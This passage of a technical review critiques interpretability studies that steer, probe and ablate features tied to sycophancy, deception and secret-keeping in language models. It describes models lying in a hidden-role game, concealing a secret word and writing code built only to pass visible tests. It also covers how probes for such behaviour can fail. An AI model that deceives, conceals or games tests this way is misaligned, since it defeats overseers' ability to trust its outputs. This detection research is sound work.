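Steering only the prompt reproduced nearly the whole effect on SmolLM3, including the push toward "Agree." Steering only the assistant's turn removed most of that push. It left a small effect in the expected direction on SmolLM3 and Tülu, and none on OLMo.

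The choice of which tokens to steer matters because a model computes its reply partly from the activations of earlier tokens. Steering only the prompt changes the model's representation of the user's message, and affects the answer only through that change. Steering only the reply leaves that representation intact and changes the computation that produces the answer. A feature that helps produce sycophancy should therefore still affect it when a researcher steers only the reply. In the 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers steered every token, so either change could have produced their results.

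The separation isn't perfect, since a model may begin planning its answer while it processes the prompt. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also steers far more tokens in the prompt, which contains a whole biography, than in the reply, which consists of a letter and a few formatting tokens. Steering the reply could have a small effect only because it changes so few tokens. The open-ended prompts, which produce longer replies, would allow a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not run the position test on them.

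### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to a concept when the model reads about it, from output features, which make the model produce the concept when a researcher increases their activation. They found that few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features score highly as both. When they discarded features that had little effect on the output, steering with SAE features worked two to three times as well.

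Features are named for what they detect, so a feature named "deception" may not affect whether the model deceives, and the features that do may have unrelated names. The shared-representation claim requires one feature that both detects deception and makes the model deceive, so researchers have to test for each separately.

Probe directions can have the same problem. Suppose that one number in an activation is c + n and another is n, where c is the strength of a concept and n is unrelated noise. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, because

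(c + n) − n = c

The probe's direction is (1, −1). But when the concept becomes stronger, only the first number changes, so the activation moves along (1, 0). Difference in means would also give (1, 0) if the noise averaged out. Steering with the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which the concept never affects.

Fel and colleagues found a similar difference in an image model that classified birds as land birds or water birds but could use the background as a shortcut. They penalized the model during training for relying on a background direction. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was about 90% when they used a difference-in-means direction and about 80% when they used a probe's direction.

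A direction that steers a model well can still be poor at detecting the behavior. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used its sycophancy directions to score the models' training data. For Tülu, adding the direction at the layer used for scoring had raised sycophancy by 20 points on the open-ended prompts, but the dataset that scored highest on that direction consisted of grade-school math problems. Across the three models, high-scoring examples often had named characters, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the pool, and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun."

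The researchers use these scores as evidence about which stage of training exposes models to the most sycophancy. This assumes that the direction detects sycophancy in text, which a steering experiment cannot establish. The math problems suggest that it at least partly detects something else.

### Steering with features labeled "deception"

DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in their hidden-role game by steering more than 100 features labeled as related to deception, including one labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods." In the version with snails and slugs, the model was secretly the Slugmaster but told the other players, "I am a Snail." It kept lying when the researchers turned the features down as far as the steering tool allowed. Turning features up didn't stop the lies either, but that would be expected if the features promoted deception.

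Steering did stop the model from mentioning bananas when the researchers adjusted a feature labeled "Bananas and banana-related concepts." They concluded that topics are easier to control than deception. However, the banana test measured control over a topic, while the deception test measured control over a behavior. If the deception features were topic features, turning them down should have made the model talk less about deception without making it more honest. Counting references to lying in the model's speeches and reasoning would test this.

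The features may also have been inactive, in which case setting them to zero would change nothing. DeLeeuw's team had found that most of their deception features were inactive during lies, though in Gemma rather than Llama. The failure is good evidence that the labels are a poor guide to steering, but weaker evidence that Llama has no feature that controls lying.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* reports much more success with the small model Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input. The researchers wrote 100 prompts in which the system prompt gives the model a secret word to keep hidden and the user asks for the word. They counted a reply as non-deceptive if it revealed the word and deceptive otherwise.

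To find relevant features, the researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and traced which features influenced one another as the model produced its answer. They kept a feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed the secret word. This gave them 112 features, and they tested the ten that appeared in the most prompts. Turning these down made the model reveal the secret word in every case where it had kept it hidden. Turning them up made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it.

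These results show that the features affect whether the model keeps a secret, but keeping a secret need not involve deception. Under the study's rule, the reply "I can't share that" would count as deceptive even though it is truthful, and so would a garbled reply that happened to leave out the word.

Turning down the features may also change how the model processes the system prompt. If the model no longer represents the instruction to keep the word hidden, it may reveal the word for that reason alone. Steering only on the system prompt in one run and only on the reply in another would help separate these possibilities. Another control would give the model a harmless instruction, such as to write the word in capital letters, and turn down features found by tracing from "capital." If the model stopped using capitals, the method would just be a good way to make a model ignore an instruction.

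Turning the ten features up made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had hidden it, which is hard to reconcile with the features being for concealment. Stronger secrecy features may make the model talk about the secret. The intervention may also have been too strong, since it raised each feature to six times its original level. Turning a feature down was just as extreme, because subtracting five times its level left it at −4 times the original. The researchers tested only this strength.

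Their statistical tests show which features on the list are most effective, but not whether features unrelated to secrecy would work too. The ten features did significantly better than random groups drawn from the other 102. Turning down a pair labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" made the model reveal the word in every case, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs drawn from the other eight. But every feature in these control groups was already on the list because steering it had changed an answer.

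Another difference is that DeLeeuw's team chose features by their labels, while the transcoder researchers chose only features that affected the output. This may explain much of the difference in success, though hiding a word was also easier to disrupt than a lie that helps the model win a game.

### What steering implies about claims of experience

How such features are interpreted matters greatly for *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025). The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with features related to deception and role-play after prompts that directed the model's attention to its own processing. Turning the features down made the model claim subjective experience more often, and turning them up had the opposite effect. Turning them down also improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that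 invite common misconceptions.

If the features control whether the model says what it believes, the result suggests that its usual denials of experience are insincere. Its claims with the features turned down would then be closer to its beliefs, although those beliefs could still be wrong. If the features control role-play, turning them down might make the model play less strongly the AI assistant character that developers trained to deny having experiences. The model would then write more like the people in its training text, who do have experiences, and neither its denials nor its claims of experience would need to be lies.

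The features could also affect style, for example by promoting cautious phrases such as "As an AI," which usually lead to a denial. A push toward "yes" is a less likely explanation, because many TruthfulQA questions can be answered correctly only by rejecting a popular belief.

The TruthfulQA result makes it more plausible that the features are related to truth. But a model that repeats a popular myth may have learned the myth from its training text, so a wrong answer on TruthfulQA is not necessarily a lie. Turning up a feature for misinformation could make the model repeat more myths even if that feature plays no role when the model lies. The experiment by DeLeeuw's team is closer to a test of lying, because their model had been told its role and denied it. Turning down deception-labeled features in Llama 3.3 70B did not make it honest in that experiment, though the two studies may have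 used different features.

Questions with known answers would provide a better test. A researcher could steer the same features and ask the model whether it ate breakfast this morning or has ever broken a bone. If turning the features down also made the model claim to have eaten breakfast, greater honesty could not explain its claims of experience. If the model still said it had not eaten breakfast but claimed experience, a general tendency to write like a human would be a less likely explanation. The researcher could then give the model a fact to conceal and check whether turning down the same features makes it tell the truth.

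## Checking that an intervention is specific to the behavior

Suppose steering against a supposed sycophancy direction makes a model agree less often with users who are wrong. The direction may represent sycophancy, or the steering may have made the model less willing to agree with anyone. A specificity test distinguishes these explanations by also measuring a legitimate behavior that resembles the target, in this case agreement with users who are right. For the car dealer's chatbot, a researcher who steers against false denials of tampering should check that the chatbot still denies tampering when the records show none.

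The two behaviors need similar starting rates, because otherwise a general effect can look specific to one of them. If a model agrees with 95% of true claims and 2% of false ones, a general push toward disagreement will lower the first rate and barely change the second, which is already near zero. A general push toward agreement will raise the second rate and barely change the first, which is already near 100%.

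### Both sides of the same topic

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct agrees with opposite opinions. In one conversation, a user says that cats are better pets than dogs and asks whether the model agrees. In another, the user says that dogs are better. A model that agrees both times is following the user. Asking only once can mislead, because the model may already share the user's opinion. Llama agreed in 90% of replies that books are better than movies, but in only 16% that movies are better than books, so it seems to prefer books.

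The 25 topics ranged from matters of taste to settled facts, and Buchan sampled 20 replies to each side. On seven topics, Llama agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Six of these were matters of taste, such as tea versus coffee, and the seventh was whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. The proper comparison was agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round.

Buchan computed a difference in means that points from agreement toward disagreement, using activations at the last token before the reply. Adding twice this direction at layer 8 cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It cut agreement with true statements by 14%, from 96%. (That second starting rate matches the average for five of the six true statements. The sixth, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, started at 55%. Across the whole category,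 agreement fell by 20%.)

The direction is therefore not specific to sycophancy. A test that used only the false sides of the factual topics would have missed this, because Llama accepted those less than 6% of the time to begin with. The rates of the two kinds of agreement fell by very different amounts, so Buchan argues that the direction carries a general signal for agreement, to which sycophantic agreement is more susceptible, and does not promote disagreement uniformly. A random direction, tested on some of the items, produced a difference of 7 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 for the real direction.

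The evidence against a uniform increase in disagreement is weaker than the matched starting rates suggest. On the sycophantic topics, agreement fell from 93% to about 10%, a drop of 4.8 in log-odds. The same drop would take a statement from 96% to 16%, but agreement with the true statements stayed at about 82%. However, Llama affirmed three of the true statements in all 20 replies, which is compatible with a probability of 95% or of 99.99%. From 99.99%, a drop of 4.8 in log-odds leaves 98.8%. The intervention could therefore have lowered the log-odds of both kinds of agreement equally, with a visible effect mainly where Llama was less sure. A researcher could check this by matching the items on their "YES" and "NO" logits before sampling any replies.

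Some of the gap may also reflect a difference between opinions and facts, because nearly all the sycophantic topics are matters of taste and the counterpart consists of facts. Llama's agreement with the first side also fell by 65% on topics where Buchan expected it to have a preference, such as remote work, and on several of these it was not agreeing with both sides.

Buchan measured how often the model agreed with each side of a topic before steering, and found that the lower of the two rates predicted the effect of steering. The correlation was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. This could help predict side effects. But if the effect is an average over both sides, part of the correlation results from how the effect is calculated, because when the model already rejects one side, only the other side's rate can fall. Buchan notes that the measure may reflect how shallow the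 agreement is rather than sycophancy.

### Distinct subspaces and an indifferent direction

Buchan then asked whether Llama represents the two kinds of agreement differently. For each kind, the activations vary mostly along a few directions, which together span a subspace. Two subspaces with k directions each have k principal angles, θ₁ to θₖ, which measure how far apart their closest directions are. Their similarity is

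(cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θₖ) / k

The similarity is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. With ten directions each, it was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 when Buchan divided the same activations at random. Yet the steering direction lay about equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the one for sycophantic agreement and 33% in the one for agreement with true statements. With five or twenty directions, the ratio between the two shares stayed between 0.90 and 0.97.

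Buchan concludes that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement but that this direction cannot be used to exploit the distinction. The second claim is well supported, but the first is less certain because one set of activations comes from conversations about pets and coffee and the other from ones about vaccines and the moon landing. Random divisions spread every topic over both groups, so the random groups would look more alike than the original two even if Llama represented all agreement in the same way. A fairer baseline would divide the sycophantic topics into two groups and compare those.

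Changing the prompt altered both the sycophancy and the side effects. The original prompt told Llama to act as "a friend having a casual conversation." Buchan tried two other prompts on a few of the items and steered at half the original strength.

| Prompt | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| No persona | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
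| Expert giving an honest assessment | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

Without the friend persona, there was almost no sycophancy to remove, and steering did the most damage to true answers. A developer who tested the direction only with the friend persona would have seen a large drop in sycophancy and little damage to true answers. The figures for true statements come from about 30 replies to three statements, so they are only approximate. Buchan could not repeat the specificity test on Mistral-7B, where steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

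Small specificity checks can easily miss harm of this size. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that Qwen 3 32B, when steered toward a skeptic or a judge, answered correctly on all 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false. Only the true claims test whether steering made the model too disagreeable. If it made the model reject 14% of true claims, the model would still get all eight right about 30% of the time (0.86⁸). Steering Qwen in random directions at the same strength also lowered its preference for the sycophantic answer, by 0.76 in log-odds on average. The effects of the skeptic, judge and devil's advocate directions were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than that average. On Gemma 2 27B, where random directions had little effect, the effects of these three directions were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations larger than the random average.

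### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that steering with any one of their directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise barely affects the other two behaviors.

Their data consist of arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in. The user's claim is right or wrong, the reply agrees or disagrees, and some replies also praise the user. To make the praise clearly excessive, the prompts introduce the user as a mathematics professor, whom the reply may call brilliant for asking about 18 − 12. The researchers computed each direction by difference in means at the end of the reply, then steered the model on new examples. At each layer they calculated

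selectivity = change in the target behavior / max(1, largest change in another behavior)

Both changes are in percentage points, and the 1 prevents a tiny side effect from producing a very large score. A layer counted as selective if the target changed by at least 3 points and the selectivity was at least 3. For sycophantic agreement, 54% of the layers in Qwen3-30B and 41% of those in Llama-3.1-8B were selective. The table gives the average change in the target over all layers, followed by the average of the largest side effect, in percentage points.

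| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 / 1.02 | 7.09 / 0.55 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.67 / 0.40 | 7.55 / 2.20 |
| Praise | 9.34 / 0.42 | 38.75 / 7.89 |

These scores can't show whether steering was specific to one kind of agreement, because the two kinds started at opposite extremes. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer, so without steering it almost never accepted a false claim and almost always accepted a true one. Half of the claims were true, so sycophantic agreement started near 0% and genuine agreement near its maximum of 50%. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A direction for agreement in general would have produced the same pattern. Adding it would raise only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum, and subtracting it would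 lower only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

A harder test avoids this by using questions that invite popular misconceptions. Qwen3-30B initially agreed with false claims in 49.8% of replies and with true ones in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. Subtracting the sycophancy direction lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 points (9% of its starting rate) and agreement with true claims by 0.2 points (3%). Adding the direction for genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points, nearly half of its starting rate, and agreement with false claims by 0.9 points. These effects are small for a steering strength eight times that of the main experiment, but they favor separate directions for sycophancy and genuine agreement.

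In a test with several turns of pressure, adding the sycophancy direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, while adding the genuine agreement direction made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. The difference was much smaller for how often the model reversed its position, which increased by 0.14 with the sycophancy direction and 0.10 with the genuine agreement direction.

### Why the two studies may disagree

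The way each study built its contrast sets explains much of the difference. Let g be the vector that agreeing with the user adds to an activation, and f the vector that a false reply adds. Sycophantic agreement then has both, genuine agreement has only g, a mistaken disagreement has only f, and a correct disagreement has neither. Vennemeyer's team compared each behavior with everything else. If the four kinds of reply are equally common, the resulting directions are

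sycophantic agreement: (g + f) − ⅓(g + f) = ⅔(g + f)

genuine agreement: g − ⅓(g + 2f) = ⅔(g − f)

When g and f are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these directions is

(|g|² − |f|²) / (|g|² + |f|²)

In early layers, the model's activations carry little information about whether the reply is true, so the general falsehood vector f is short and the cosine is close to 1. Once f is about as long as the general agreement vector g, the cosine is close to 0. These two vectors could therefore reproduce the reported fall from 0.99 to 0.07, even if the model had no representation of sycophancy.

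The same two vectors could make steering selective. Adding g + f pushes the model toward agreeing and toward answering falsely. These pushes favor the same answer when the user is wrong, but they favor opposite answers and partly cancel when the user is right, so genuine agreement changes little. The researchers also checked that steering still worked after they removed the other behaviors' directions, but removing g − f from g + f changes almost nothing when the two are nearly perpendicular.

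Buchan instead subtracted all agreement from all disagreement. On the factual topics, Llama mostly accepted true statements and rejected false ones, so its replies were correct in both sets and f largely cancels. The difference is mainly g, plus whatever represents the truth of the user's statement. Steering against g should reduce agreement with everyone, and it did. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither isolates anything specific to sycophancy.

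To look for that, a researcher could use the interaction from the two-by-two design:

(sycophantic − genuine agreement) − (mistaken − correct disagreement)

If the model represents only agreement (g) and error (f), this difference is (g + f − g) − (f − 0) = 0. Finding the same nonzero vector on new topics would be better evidence that the model represents deferring to a user as more than agreement plus error.

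Buchan and Vennemeyer's team also read activations at different points. Buchan used the token just before the model began its own reply. Vennemeyer's team used the end of replies built from templates, where the activation can reflect a false statement already in the reply.

The evidence that praise is separate doesn't depend on this argument, because the researchers varied praise independently of whether the claim was true. Steering with the praise direction on the misconception questions changed agreement by at most 0.2 points. Praise consists of added words, so the praise direction may represent complimentary language rather than a motive to please.

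The answer may also differ between models. Baez and colleagues steered with separate directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, each direction worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11. The opinion direction could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual direction could change it by only 19. Buchan's sycophantic topics were mostly opinions and Vennemeyer's were all facts, so the two studies' results from Llama models may concern different kinds of sycophancy.

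### A direction that vanishes on new questions

Before testing whether a direction is specific, a researcher should check that it also appears in examples that weren't used to find it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) sets out a protocol for this check and applies it to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model answered a trivia question, received one of four scripted objections, and answered again. When their first answer was correct, the two models switched to a wrong answer 42% and 43% of the time.

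The candidate direction came from activations at the last token before the second answer. For each question where the model gave in to some objections and resisted others, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between the two outcomes. They averaged these differences over questions, so questions on which the model always gives in could not dominate the result.

In a pilot with 26 cases of each kind from 13 questions, the Qwen direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples that produced it. Tested on questions left out of the calculation, it scored 0.53, which is chance. The first score was high because each example contributes its own noise to the direction and then scores well on it. Suppose that the activations are pure noise with D independent dimensions of equal variance, and that the groups contain n₁ and n₀ examples. The direction will separate the averages of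 its own training groups by about

√[D (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

standard deviations. With 26 examples in each group, 20 dimensions of noise give a separation of 1.24 and an AUROC of 0.81. Qwen's activations have 1,536 numbers each, so a false direction of this strength is easy to find. With the full sample of 143 cases of giving in and 212 of resisting, the same 20 dimensions would give an AUROC of about 0.63. The researchers observed 0.62.

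Their protocol has four safeguards:

- They leave out whole questions, because conversations about the same question share most of their text.
- They shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the entire procedure, which shows what scores meaningless labels produce.
- They run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, namely whether the prompt contains an objection at all.
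- They fix a passing score in advance, an AUROC of at least 0.70 that also exceeds the shuffled average by two standard deviations.

Neither model passed. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.582 in Qwen, just above the shuffled threshold of 0.574, and 0.548 in Llama, below its threshold of 0.581. Qwen's small margin is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the best of 28 layers. The wording of the objections could also have raised the scores. The models always chose their most probable next token, so different outcomes on the same question must have followed differently worded objections. A direction that only tracked which wording was more effective could therefore score slightly above chance.

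The procedure detected whether an objection was present with an AUROC of 1.000, which rules out a broken pipeline. But an extra message is so easy to recognize that the result is little evidence that the method could find a subtle signal. A stricter check would add a weak artificial signal to the activations and increase its strength until the procedure detects it.

Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to remove the direction and observe the effect only if it passed testing. It failed, so they did not run that experiment. Their result does not cover directions at other tokens or inside individual components, patterns that no single direction captures, or larger models. But it is good reason to distrust a direction supported only by its score on a few dozen training examples.

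### Removing a direction

Ablation tests whether the model needs a direction when it behaves normally. If v has length 1, removing it from an activation x gives

x − (x · v)v

If a model uses the same direction to describe deception and to deceive, ablating that direction should make the model lie less and also make it worse at recognizing lies in stories. A researcher would therefore measure lying, understanding of stories about liars, and a comparable skill, such as understanding stories about gamblers. An effect on lying alone would suggest that the direction is specific to the behavior, while a decline in all three would suggest general damage.

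Ablation can also push activations into states that never occur in normal use. Activation patching reduces this risk by replacing an activation with one from a matched run of the same model. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses two versions of each question, one plain and one with a user's opinion. It reports that moving a late-layer activation from the plain run into the opinion run lowered Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and that patching in the opposite direction raised it to 47%.

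A swap that late may just transfer the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this. In the plain run, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chooses option D, helium. In the opinion run, the user says "I believe the answer is (B)," and the model switches to B, hydrogen. In the control run, the user gives no opinion, but the researchers exchange the letters so that helium becomes B. The model's answer changes from D to B in both the opinion and control runs, but it defers to the user only in the opinion run.

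They swapped the last token's activation from the plain run into each of the others and measured how far the preference for D returned. With Δ for the logit of D minus that of B,

restoration = (Δ after the swap − Δ before it) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ before the swap)

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means full restoration. In the control run, swaps had almost no effect until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the opinion run, they began to have an effect around layer 12. The layers in between therefore carry something about the user's opinion before the model has retrieved its answer.

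Chen and colleagues traced sycophantic agreement to a small set of attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely lowered accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, so the heads do not just copy a letter or word. Only four of the ten stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and some of the heads involved in that case seem to suppress the original answer instead of promoting the user's.

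The accuracy check doesn't show that the heads are specific to sycophancy, because plain questions don't include a user's opinion. A proper test would use questions that the model gets wrong and the user gets right. If ablation also stopped the model from accepting those corrections, the heads would carry users' opinions in general, and ablating them would remove a useful ability as well as reduce sycophancy.

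In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for attention heads that matter for both sycophancy and lying, and found substantial overlap in twelve open models. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts only went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads register that the user is wrong and help the model resist agreeing. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 50%, which is uninformative if half the statements were true, because guessing would also score about 50%.

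Chen's team argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness (the vector f), since Pandey found them by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones. Pandey's results also show that two behaviors can share heads without sharing a direction, because a head can carry different information on different occasions. Agreement with opinions on contested questions involved many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with a cosine below 0.14.

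### Decoding a signal and finding what uses it

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe relies on are also the ones that drive the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False." The probe's truth direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They split the activations into 16,384 SAE features and ranked these once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100.

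The researchers next ablated sets of 16 features, taken from the activations just before the answer. "Shared" features rank high on both lists. The set in the second row was chosen by how much each feature contributes to the probe's score. This contribution depends on both how active the feature is and its direction.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
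| Features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Shared features | 12.1% |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Features with the greatest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's score about three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. Identifying the mechanism by closeness to the probe's direction would therefore have picked mostly the wrong features. A feature can align with that direction but rarely be active, or be active but have little effect on later layers.

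Even the effective features did not control honesty. In one run of 800 statements, ablating shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The researchers treat this consistent shift toward "False" as a sign that the features are causal. The raw counts exaggerate the consistency because Gemma had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, so the ratio is about 3 to 1 when comparing rates, not the 21 to 1 from comparing counts. The experiment shows that the features control the model's answer, but a researcher who counted only changed answers could have mistaken this for control over deception.

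Removing the whole direction left 82% of the answers unchanged. The model may still use the direction on those statements, because this test detects only changes in the logits that are large enough to reverse the answer. Measuring the shift in the logits would reveal smaller effects.

A failed ablation of a few features is even harder to interpret. If a lie depends on 1,000 features that each contribute equally, removing 16 of them takes away only 1.6% of the signal. The model may also have redundant features. Suppose it lies whenever f₁ + f₂ is greater than 1, and both features have a level of 2. Removing either one leaves a sum of 2, so the model still lies, but removing both would stop it. Pandey reports a possible case of this. Ablating the shared heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not have the effect it had in smaller models, while removing the sycophancy direction from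 the activations still raised sycophancy by 27 points. Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy, but the failure alone does not show this, because the ablation would also fail if the heads did not matter.

A behavior can also depend on two partly independent routes. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), intervening on one direction in the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior, and intervening on another during the reply closed 21.0%. Together they closed 74.9%, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Intervening only on the second would have left most of the sycophancy in place.

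Ablating progressively larger sets of features helps when a signal is spread across many of them. The effect need not grow steadily with the size of the set, so results at several sizes are more informative than a result at one. When Tiwari's team removed more of the shared features, the percentage of answers that changed rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126, because the last features removed pushed the answer the other way.

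An SAE may also have failed to capture the signal. Tiwari and colleagues examined a second probe, on Qwen3-8B, that distinguishes code that solves the problem from code written only to pass the visible tests. The probe's average margin between the two kinds of code was 3.84 on the real activations but only 1.00 on the SAE's reconstruction, so 74% of the margin came from the part of the activations that the SAE missed. Ablating 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations. A researcher who doesn't check how much of a probe's margin survives reconstruction, which takes one extra calculation, could remove every relevant SAE feature without realizing that most of the signal remains.

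## A published claim put through the tests: warnings and vulnerable code

Enkhbayar (2025) claims in *Learning from Negative Examples* that "describing X" and "performing X" activate overlapping features in language models. The claim is broad, but the evidence comes from code with security flaws, not from deception or sycophancy. A model may write such code by mistake, so the behavior is closer to error than to lying. Still, the claim has the same structure as one about deception or sycophancy, and software tests can check whether code is vulnerable without anyone judging a motive.

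SQL injection is a typical flaw. Suppose a program looks up a customer by name and pastes whatever the user types into the database command. An attacker can then type a command instead of a name. A secure version puts a placeholder in the command and sends the name separately, so the database never runs the user's text as a command.

### Training on code marked "DO NOT USE"

Enkhbayar trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on several kinds of text about vulnerabilities, each mixed with clean code. The trained models wrote functions for tasks such as database queries and logins, and Enkhbayar counted how many outputs contained vulnerable code or the warning labels.

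| Training text | Vulnerable code | Warning labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect references, such as news of breaches | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

To explain why the warnings made so little difference, Enkhbayar looked at SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while it wrote vulnerable code with a warning, vulnerable code without one, and secure code. Feature 8684 had a level of 150 to 180 on both kinds of vulnerable code and under 20 on secure code. A linear probe trained on outputs without warnings classified the outputs with warnings as vulnerable with 100% confidence. Enkhbayar concluded that warning about a vulnerability and implementing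 one are "the same operation" for the model.

### What a non-significant difference can show

Enkhbayar describes the rates after direct and warned training as statistically indistinguishable (p > 0.05) but doesn't give the number of outputs. All six rates for vulnerable code are multiples of 1/30, so each may come from 30 outputs, with 25 vulnerable after direct training and 23 after warned training. But 30 outputs couldn't produce the 12% for warning labels, while 60 or 150 could produce every figure in the table.

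If there were 30 outputs per condition, the p-value for the difference between direct and warned training is about 0.75, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warnings runs from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 14. At that sample size, even a drop from 83% to 60% would not have been significant. With 150 outputs per condition, the interval would run from a reduction of about 16 points to an increase of 2.

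A non-significant result therefore doesn't establish that warned and direct training are equally effective. To support that, a researcher would choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and show that the difference is smaller. If both true rates are 80%, an equivalence test with an 80% chance of success needs about

n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 274

outputs per condition. It also needs several training runs, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, and Enkhbayar doesn't report any repeated runs.

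Other comparisons in the table are much clearer. Even with 30 outputs, the difference between warned training and no training (23 vulnerable outputs against 5) has a p-value below 0.0001. But the prose condition matters most for the claim, because its training text describes vulnerabilities and contains no vulnerable code. At the same sample size, the difference between it and the untrained model (10 against 5) has a p-value of about 0.23. A model trained on the same amount of prose about another programming subject would be a better baseline than the untrained model, since any further training might change how a model writes code.

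### The cell that the feature comparison leaves out

The three kinds of output in the feature comparison fill only three cells of the two-by-two design.

| | The model writes vulnerable code | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The text discusses vulnerabilities** | Code with a warning: 150–180 | Not measured |
| **The text does not** | Code without a warning: 150–180 | Secure code: under 20 |

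The model writes vulnerable code with or without a warning, so the warning condition combines describing with doing. The warning barely changed the level of feature 8684, so the feature probably doesn't represent the topic of vulnerabilities. It could represent the behavior, a general concept, or some pattern in the code. Only a test on prose about vulnerabilities, without vulnerable code, can show whether the feature responds to description alone. Enkhbayar trained Llama on such prose but didn't include it in the feature comparison.

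Some of Llama's outputs could also fill the cell. After warned training, every output contained a warning but only 76.7% contained vulnerable code, so the other 23.3% must have warned about code without the flaw. A researcher could run those outputs and the prose through Gemma and measure the level of feature 8684. This would take very little work because Gemma-2-2B and its SAEs are public.

The feature's label suggests that it responds to a code pattern. Enkhbayar describes it as tracking code execution, based on annotations from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE features. Such labels are often rough. Feature 2878 of the same SAE has three automatically generated labels, "sequences of code or structured formatting elements," "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators," and none has a score for accuracy. If "code execution" is roughly right for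 feature 8684, it might respond to commands built from user input, which would be more common in the vulnerable code.

Enkhbayar also ran a statistical check on 47 candidate features, using a method from *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A feature passes if it predicts the label clearly better than its knockoff. Eleven features passed, including 8684, at a setting that allows about one in ten of the passing features to be false discoveries. This makes it less likely that 8684 differs between vulnerable and secure code only by chance, but a feature that represents pasting text into commands would also pass.

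### A gap that seems too large

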